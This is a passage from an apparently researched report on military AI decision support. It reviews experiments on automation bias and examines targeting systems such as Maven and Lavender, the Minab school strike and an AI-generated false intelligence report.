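In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The civilians came from a 2022 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn on 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most about AI.

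Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually offered an identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for participants to check the advice themselves.

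These are the results for the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| Followed wrong advice, model estimate for trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

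The figures of 9.0 per cent for civilians and 3.9 for cadets understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. Its 95 per cent intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did.

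Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes lessons on AI, may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The idea has little support in their own model, where a participant's background in AI did not predict errors. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the civilians lived in nine countries and answered three years earlier. Cadets expect to make decisions like these for a living, so they may have tried harder. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Practice scores did not predict errors in the model either, but people who can do a task have more reason to stick to their answers.

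Cadets also changed their answer more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they believed testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The civilians' figures were almost equal (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and it was a sensible response to the information they had. But the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description, so the cadets' extra trust in the supposedly tested adviser was not warranted.

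### Were the cadets averse to good advice?

At face value, the table shows that participants rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and that cadets did no better than civilians in this respect. Kahn and colleagues draw both conclusions, but the counts behind them suggest a problem.

They counted someone as following the advice only if that person switched to it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

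The switching figures can be roughly adjusted for how often participants needed correcting. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, or about 258 of the cadets' 516. If cadets were right at first as often as in practice, they needed correcting in only about 59 of those 258 rounds, and they switched in 29. On the same assumptions, civilians needed correcting in about 380 rounds and switched in 78. So cadets may have accepted about half of the useful corrections and civilians only a fifth. The estimate is shaky because practice had no time limit, and people probably did worse under time pressure. Still, cadets may have been better than civilians at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice, and the published figures may not show this.

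This adviser was right only half the time, like the robot in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues. Ignoring it was the better policy for anyone who did better than chance and could not check the advice, so "aversion" is an odd name for that choice.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky's *Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest of these studies and the closest to a real system. They recreated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested its effect on strike decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

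*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

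The second experiment added three points of source data to each proposed strike, according to a reader who summarised the paper's tables in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The same reader reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, the operator's own traits and attitudes affect strike approvals independently of the AI.

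The finding is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer information from a computer to information from a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they rely on computers too little, because a difference in approval rates does not show which rate was right. Suppose that officers should refuse half of 100 proposed strikes, but approve 80 when the intelligence comes from people and 70 when it comes from an AI. They are warier of the AI, but still approve at least 20 strikes that they should have refused.

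Participants also knew that researchers were watching. Another commenter on Schneier's site wondered whether this made them more careful than they would be at work. The worldwide argument over AI targeting in Gaza makes this somewhat more plausible, because by 2026 an Israeli officer would know which answer looked more responsible.

Officers' wariness of AI may not limit the number of strikes much. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the human-found targets and only 40 per cent of the AI's, they would authorise 80 strikes a year from the first and 7,300 from the second. The approval rates are invented, but the AI generates so many more targets that almost any plausible rates would still lead to more strikes. Shereshevsky regards the growth in lawful targets as a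 more profound risk than deference to AI, though his argument is theoretical and the experiment did not test it.

### Does more acceptance mean better judgement?

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanatory features reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. An explanation can raise approval either by helping people recognise good recommendations or by making every recommendation more persuasive, so these results do not establish that explanations improve decisions.

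The invented figures below show why approval rates cannot settle this. Out of 100 recommended targets, 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 62 |
| Explanation that makes everything more convincing | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 74 |
| Explanation that helps expose errors | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% | 86 |

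Both explanations raise approval, and the merely convincing one raises it more. It also increases the number of correct decisions, because most of the recommendations were right, but it leads to four more strikes on wrong targets. An armed force could overlook these errors if it evaluated the software by how many recommendations its officers accepted, or even by overall accuracy. To find out which kind of explanation it had, it would need to plant wrong recommendations and compare how many its officers approved with and without the explanation.

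This explanation may be more useful than the highlighted X-rays shown to the hospital clinicians, because source data can give an officer something to judge, such as when a report was made and whether a second source supports it. If the Israeli participants approved more strikes because they now had evidence, which an officer would also want from a human analyst, closing the gap was reasonable.

The details still come from the system that made the recommendation. A third commenter on Schneier's site, who said they had worked with human intelligence analysts, pointed out that people who can see the inputs cannot tell whether they are seeing all of them. An officer may find three consistent reports convincing if the software has left out a fourth that places a family in the building.

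### A gunner's screen with and without labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a simpler aid that labels objects on a screen. They showed trainee officers from the Australian army, navy and air force twelve video clips, each about 20 seconds long. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. In each clip, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. The labels could be correct, wrong or absent, and the trainee could shoot or hold fire.

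Labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees. Again they found no significant effect.

That does not mean the labels had no effect, because only 27 people took part. In one comparison, using blurred clips of a man in military clothing with a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and about 70 per cent with no label. The difference was not statistically significant and went in an unexpected direction, so it may well be noise. But the experiment could also have missed a harmful effect of similar size.

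Objects mattered much more. One of the cameras had an unusual shape. When a stranger in military clothing took it out, the footage was clear and the label was wrong, trainees had an estimated chance of only 32 per cent of correctly holding fire.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that trainees hesitated to fire. With clear footage, they report, trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. Those figures don't fit the rest of the results. Half the clips showed a weapon, so overall accuracy should have been about 82.5 per cent, but it was 77.6 per cent. The figures would fit if 96.1 per cent of trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, but only 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. In that case, trainees shot at about four in ten of the unarmed people.

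The researchers see the trainees' preference for their own interpretation over the AI's as a sign of the value of military training, but trainees could have avoided many of these shots by heeding a correct label. They had some excuse for ignoring the labels, since half of those they saw were wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. They remained confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

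### Three months with a robot adviser

Most participants in these experiments interacted with the AI for less than half an hour. But in *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months on simulated command-and-control tasks, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human adviser.

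At the end, each cadet faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. After they had chosen, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer.

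The robot and the human had almost equal influence. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. All the cadets received advice, so the study also cannot show how many would have changed their answer just because they were asked again. Some may have taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider.

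The dilemma had no correct answer, and a good argument should sometimes change an officer's position, so the cadets who changed theirs did not necessarily rely too much on their adviser. It is more worrying that most of them changed position again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The advice contained no new facts about the battle, only a different priority. A commander whose software is set to recommend one priority may never hear the argument for another.

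### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers studying there and at the US Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from the students of these colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems used in a large war. The survey randomly varied nine features of each system, including its purpose, precision, independence and regulation, and the number of civilians it killed and soldiers it saved.

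Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. High civilian casualties lowered trust the most, to an average of 0.47. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted systems under shared human and machine control (0.68) more than fully autonomous systems (0.59) or manually operated ones. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Both American and international regulation raised trust, but use of the technology by a rival such as China made no clear difference.

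These officers would not approve a system just because it used AI. But the survey measured attitudes, and it gave respondents the AI's precision and the number of civilians it would kill before they decided whether to trust it. Someone using a system in battle would not have those facts. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

Trust in a technology can also depend on who is in danger. Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed this.

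### Planning trials in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has tested AI with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, in trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, describes the second trial, DASH 2, held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

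DASH 3 tested software that proposes whole courses of action, weighing risk, fuel, timing and routes. The U.S. Air Force reported that AI systems did this in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The comparison slightly favours the AI because it sets the best system against typical human performance, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

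Reports differ on how often the software made errors. In DASH 3, the team saw no hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), its director said in an official article quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Breaking Defense contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* likewise contrasted the Air Force's enthusiastic release about DASH 2 with a more measured assessment.

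These figures measure how well machines plan, and they are a strong reason to use them, but they don't measure whether battle managers noticed the bad plans. If a team of people writes ten plans and 48 per cent are viable, about five are bad. If software writes 30 times as many and 97 per cent are viable, nine of the 300 are bad. (The example combines results from two different trials.) The software's plans are much better on average, but its users have more bad ones to find, scattered among 291 good ones, and they are using the software to save time. A commander who picks one of its plans at random will usually get a viable one, but a reviewer who has read 50 good plans in a row may not read the next one very closely.

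### Do soldiers trust AI too much or too little?

Military service does not make people accept AI recommendations uncritically. Cadets and Israeli personnel both declined them when they were free to, and the officers whom Lushenko surveyed had firm views about which systems deserved trust. Legal and ethical writers often assume that officers will defer to AI targeting recommendations until human approval is a formality. Shereshevsky fairly objects that they have repeated this so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

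But the experiments differ from the shootdowns in ways that would mostly hide overreliance. The easier aircraft rounds met all four conditions for questioning: cadets had time to answer, a picture that did not depend on the AI, some practice at reading it, and the final say. They also had to commit to an answer before they received the advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the machine's label first and had to find a reason to doubt it.

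Officers in the survey also risked nothing by refusing a strike, and even in a real war, an officer who declines a distant target is seldom in immediate danger from it. The crew that shot down the Tornado, however, believed a missile was about to hit them. The same cautious person might refuse the strike but fire at the supposed missile, so aversion in the survey and deference in the Tornado case need not reflect different attitudes to AI.

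The unreliable advisers probably made people more sceptical too. The AI was wrong half the time in the West Point experiment, and so were the Australian labels. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armed forces will try to buy accurate systems, and the 80 per cent reliability that the Australian team recommends for future experiments may still be too low to produce the trust that people develop in a good system over months of service.

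As in the student experiments, nobody was under orders to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues recognise that if an organisation instructs personnel through its standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the organisation causes the resulting errors, and a test of individuals will not detect them. They suggest experiments on teams, and also on non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, who may behave quite differently from cadets.

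The tests were also short. West Point's survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets in Gaza, describe officers approving one suggestion after another, each within seconds. An officer who examines the first recommendation of the day carefully may hardly check the two-hundredth, and none of the experiments described here could observe that change.

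None of these experiments measured errors of omission either. In the West Point experiment, participants who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice made anyone less watchful. To test this, researchers would have to use an AI that sometimes failed to mention something important, such as a friendly aircraft or a school near the target, and count how many people noticed it unprompted. The laboratory studies with students suggest that many people would miss it.

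In all of these experiments, the AI's advice had no effect unless a person acted on it, which resembles consent control. A participant who was tired, unsure or attached to a first answer would therefore look resistant to the machine. Under veto control, the same reluctance to act would let the machine's decision stand. A better test would give one group of trained operators a consent button and another a veto, keep both on shift for several hours with a system that is nearly always right, and have a commander tell half of each group to trust it.

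## AI targeting and intelligence systems in recent wars

Since 2023, Israel and the United States have used decision-support systems in large air campaigns. These systems combine data and recommend targets to people who make the decisions. The campaigns involved long shifts and hurried commanders, conditions that were absent from the experiments. But the evidence is weaker than it is for the air-defence shootdowns. Neither country has published an inquiry that traces a strike from the software's output to the officer who approved it, so most public accounts come from journalists and their unnamed sources.

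### Maven and the people who approve its output

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. Maven now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and in March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. Users plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

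Maven operates under consent control, since it recommends targets and a commander approves them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, explains that under US doctrine the commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Target vetting, a separate process that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is optional.

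Maven also works with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and accounts of Claude's role differ. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ mostly in wording, since an officer who receives a list of points of interest from targeting software on the first day of a war will probably understand them as potential targets.

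Published figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the system that US forces used in 2026. They also measure only object identification, which is a small part of deciding whether to strike a target.

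### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli army used Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender to rate how likely individuals were to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that its new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, and that the army attacked half of them.

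The best-known account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

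The army disputes this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that, according to an intelligence official, an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. The army told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

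The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish it in 20 seconds. The army's description of its rules is therefore weak evidence of what officers did. The 20-second figure is also weak evidence, since it rests on one person's description of their own habits early in the war. It covers only the decision to accept someone as a target. Other staff then had to locate the person, estimate civilian harm and plan the strike. They could catch some mistakes, but they were unlikely to notice that the person had never belonged to Hamas.

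Staffing alone doesn't explain the short reviews. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working 12-hour shifts could finish in 26 days. Qualified officers had other work and the army wanted targets quickly, but if the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. A month's delay seems justified to find even a good share of them. In the Israeli experiment, personnel were warier of AI than of human intelligence, but this doesn't settle what happened here because none of them had a list of thousands to get through.

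### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths.

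The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The school building had once stood inside the same compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that separate entrances, a playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack.

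The US target database still listed the building as a military facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

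The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. That is at least three years after the wall went up and around the time the analyst noticed the changes, so the imagery may already have shown a school, or at least a building that no longer belonged to the base. Semafor's reporting, however, suggests that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared older images with current ones. Either way, a fresh look at the site would probably have exposed the error, and public information showed a school there.

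The entry then moved into a much faster process. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone began the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that vetting on the first day of a campaign.

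If CNN's sources are right, "automation bias" only partly describes what went wrong. Staff accepted the software's recommendation but dismissed its warnings, so they were following whichever output kept the work moving rather than deferring to the software in general. If most of the old entries were still correct, staff may also have become used to ignoring the alerts, as people do with frequent false alarms.

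### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

Anonymous officials have given different answers at different times. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they regarded as a common human error in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel and reported that an intelligence error probably caused it. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI.

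By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation were telling Bloomberg about a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI systems. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts to Bloomberg's findings and describes the office for protecting civilians as gutted. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, so that description deserves more caution than the finding about staffing cuts. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if his opinion is correct, it would hardly clear the software, since a person can base the final decision on a bad recommendation.

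These explanations are compatible. People failed to update the entry, and reliance on AI may explain why nobody rechecked it. The public evidence cannot show whether a slower, purely human process would have caught the mistake. Outdated data can contribute to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building and out-of-date databases failed to reveal the error. But with software like Maven, the same staff can act on many more entries before anyone notices that one is out of date.

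Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a "moribund" career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. That shortage complicates his first point, because commands need skilled people to verify intelligence.

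Each of the conditions for questioning was present somewhere, but no one person seems to have had them all. The analyst in 2019 had the evidence, the skill to interpret it and plenty of time, but apparently no way to change the target database. The commander in 2026 could have cancelled the strike, but the entry looked settled. The people who saw the alerts had a reason to doubt the target, but it is unknown whether they could have held it up.

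As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In the report, an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) noted in September that the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. The UN mission publicly concluded that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

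Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating reports that Palantir has upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. How much that helps depends on which sources the software consults. If it rereads the same database, it will find the same record of a naval facility. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they would like an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. That could well have identified the school, because the evidence would have come from outside the military's records.

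### The report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

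The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It is not known whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different.

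CNN had four anonymous sources for the plan to intercept the ship. Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to the passage that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces. Just before the operation, "officials dug deeper" into the report, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and stopped the operation before anything happened on the water. CNN did not identify these officials or, as Keating points out, explain how they found the error.

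There is no official account of the incident. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the cargo information originated, did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command gave no immediate comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The source may have seen the report, but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted.

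Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said publicly what the analyst could have checked or how much time there was. It fits the commanders less well, because they apparently did not know that a machine had identified the cargo. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, as the adviser aboard *Vincennes* did when he passed on the report of a descending aircraft. Advice to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them unless they knew AI was involved.

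Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. The formatting step made this worse because readers could no longer use a document's presentation to spot sloppy analysis, as they sometimes could before.

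The officials who stopped the boarding had authority, access to the underlying intelligence and enough time to examine it, because ships are slow and a boarding party has to travel. This offers limited reassurance, since they looked closely only at the last moment and might not have done so for a less alarming target. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that different military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' outputs.

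### How volume changes review

The US-Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

If N people each spend h hours checking T targets, the average staff time per target is N × h ÷ T. No public figure exists for how many people checked targets in Iran, so the staffing levels below are assumed, as is the 12-hour shift. The smallest and largest levels come from a 2024 comparison by Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the study of Patriot and Aegis. She wrote that an Army corps using Maven, with about 20 people, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had some 2,000.

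| People checking for 12 hours a day (assumed) | Staff time per target at 1,000 targets a day | Staff time per target at 433 a day, the first month's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 5 hours 32 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 55 hours |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the staff do nothing else. If two people must check each target separately, each gets half the time. Fourteen minutes may be enough to compare two satellite pictures already on the screen, but is unlikely to be enough to request a new picture, wait for it and ask a specialist what it shows.

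The table probably makes the first day look worse than it was, since planners can check many targets long before a war begins. The building in Minab had been in the database for years, so a lack of time on 28 February cannot fully explain why its entry was wrong. The number of targets matters more when they appear during the fighting. It also matters when commanders want the whole list ready by a set time, as the "compressed" timelines in Bloomberg's account suggest they did.

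Reviewers can spend more time on doubtful targets than on others. Suppose 20 people have 1,000 targets to review, 50 of which rest on old or conflicting evidence. If the staff spend ten minutes on each of the other 950, they have about an hour and a half left for each doubtful one. This works only if the software can identify the doubtful targets and the staff act on its warnings. According to CNN, such warnings existed in the Minab case, but the staff proceeded anyway.

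Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions in which AI plays a part (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is reasonable, because a commander can keep a promise that a person will approve every strike, however many there are, by allowing less time for each approval.

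### More lawful targets and fewer mistakes

Better checking addresses the danger of hitting the wrong target, but Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany worry more about attacks on lawful targets. The law of war never obliges an army to attack every target it permits. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. If software removes that last limit, destruction can approach the legal maximum, and what Shereshevsky and Shany call the principle of restraint is lost.

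Kochavi's figures and the way armies use the software both fit this argument. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value military targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Still, the 2003 targeting cell shows that a rich country could already plan a large air campaign by hiring enough people. Software makes this cheaper and lets a smaller staff do it at short notice. Shereshevsky accepts that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

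One remedy he and Shany discuss is to tighten the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if software helped select it and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Somebody would have to define "high-value", and the defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians. An army might also escape the stricter rule by going back to a less accurate method.

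AI can also reduce error. Shereshevsky grants that it may help forces distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Software can compare every entry on a list with recent images and public maps, which no staff of 20 could do in a day, and it checks the eight-hundredth entry as thoroughly as the first. The Minab case arguably supports more automation of this kind, since the analyst's note already existed and a computer could have linked it to the target entry.

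*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the US military introduced the technology. This counts against claims that AI has already made strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the same year that Project Maven began.

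More civilians can also die even when the error rate falls. If software halves an error rate of 4 per cent but raises the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, mistaken strikes rise from four to 20. An army that reports only its error rate would record this as progress. A fair comparison requires both the error rate and the number of strikes, and neither the United States nor Israel has published these figures for its AI-assisted strikes.

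### Software that assigns tasks

In most of these cases software proposes what to attack, and it can also propose who should attack it. Ukraine's GIS Arta, which soldiers have compared to a ride-hailing app, takes the position of an enemy target and matches it with a suitable gun, mortar or drone crew nearby. A commander still approves the mission, but the crew receives a target that a computer matched to it, much as the gunners in Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur army would.

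The Pentagon intends to go further with its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026. According to Schuler, the strategy covers AI-enabled battle management and decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. One of its projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for this work, which are programs that carry out several steps of a job by themselves. An agent that plans a strike will presumably pass some tasks to other software, such as requesting a new satellite image. A wrong assumption could then pass through several programs before any person sees it.

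No good public evidence shows that American or Israeli software already orders people to attack without an officer's approval. The fielded systems whose workings are public recommend a plan or a pairing of weapon and target, and a person turns the recommendation into an order. The officer's approval is a real safeguard if the officer can reject the recommendation, but a weaker one if many more are waiting and the officer's staff can no longer produce an alternative by hand.

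In the last week of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Keating describes its purpose as overseeing the deployment of drones and artificial intelligence, which could involve restricting their use as well as expanding it. The stated purpose does not specify which of its systems will be under consent control and which under veto control.

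## Who may refuse a machine-generated order

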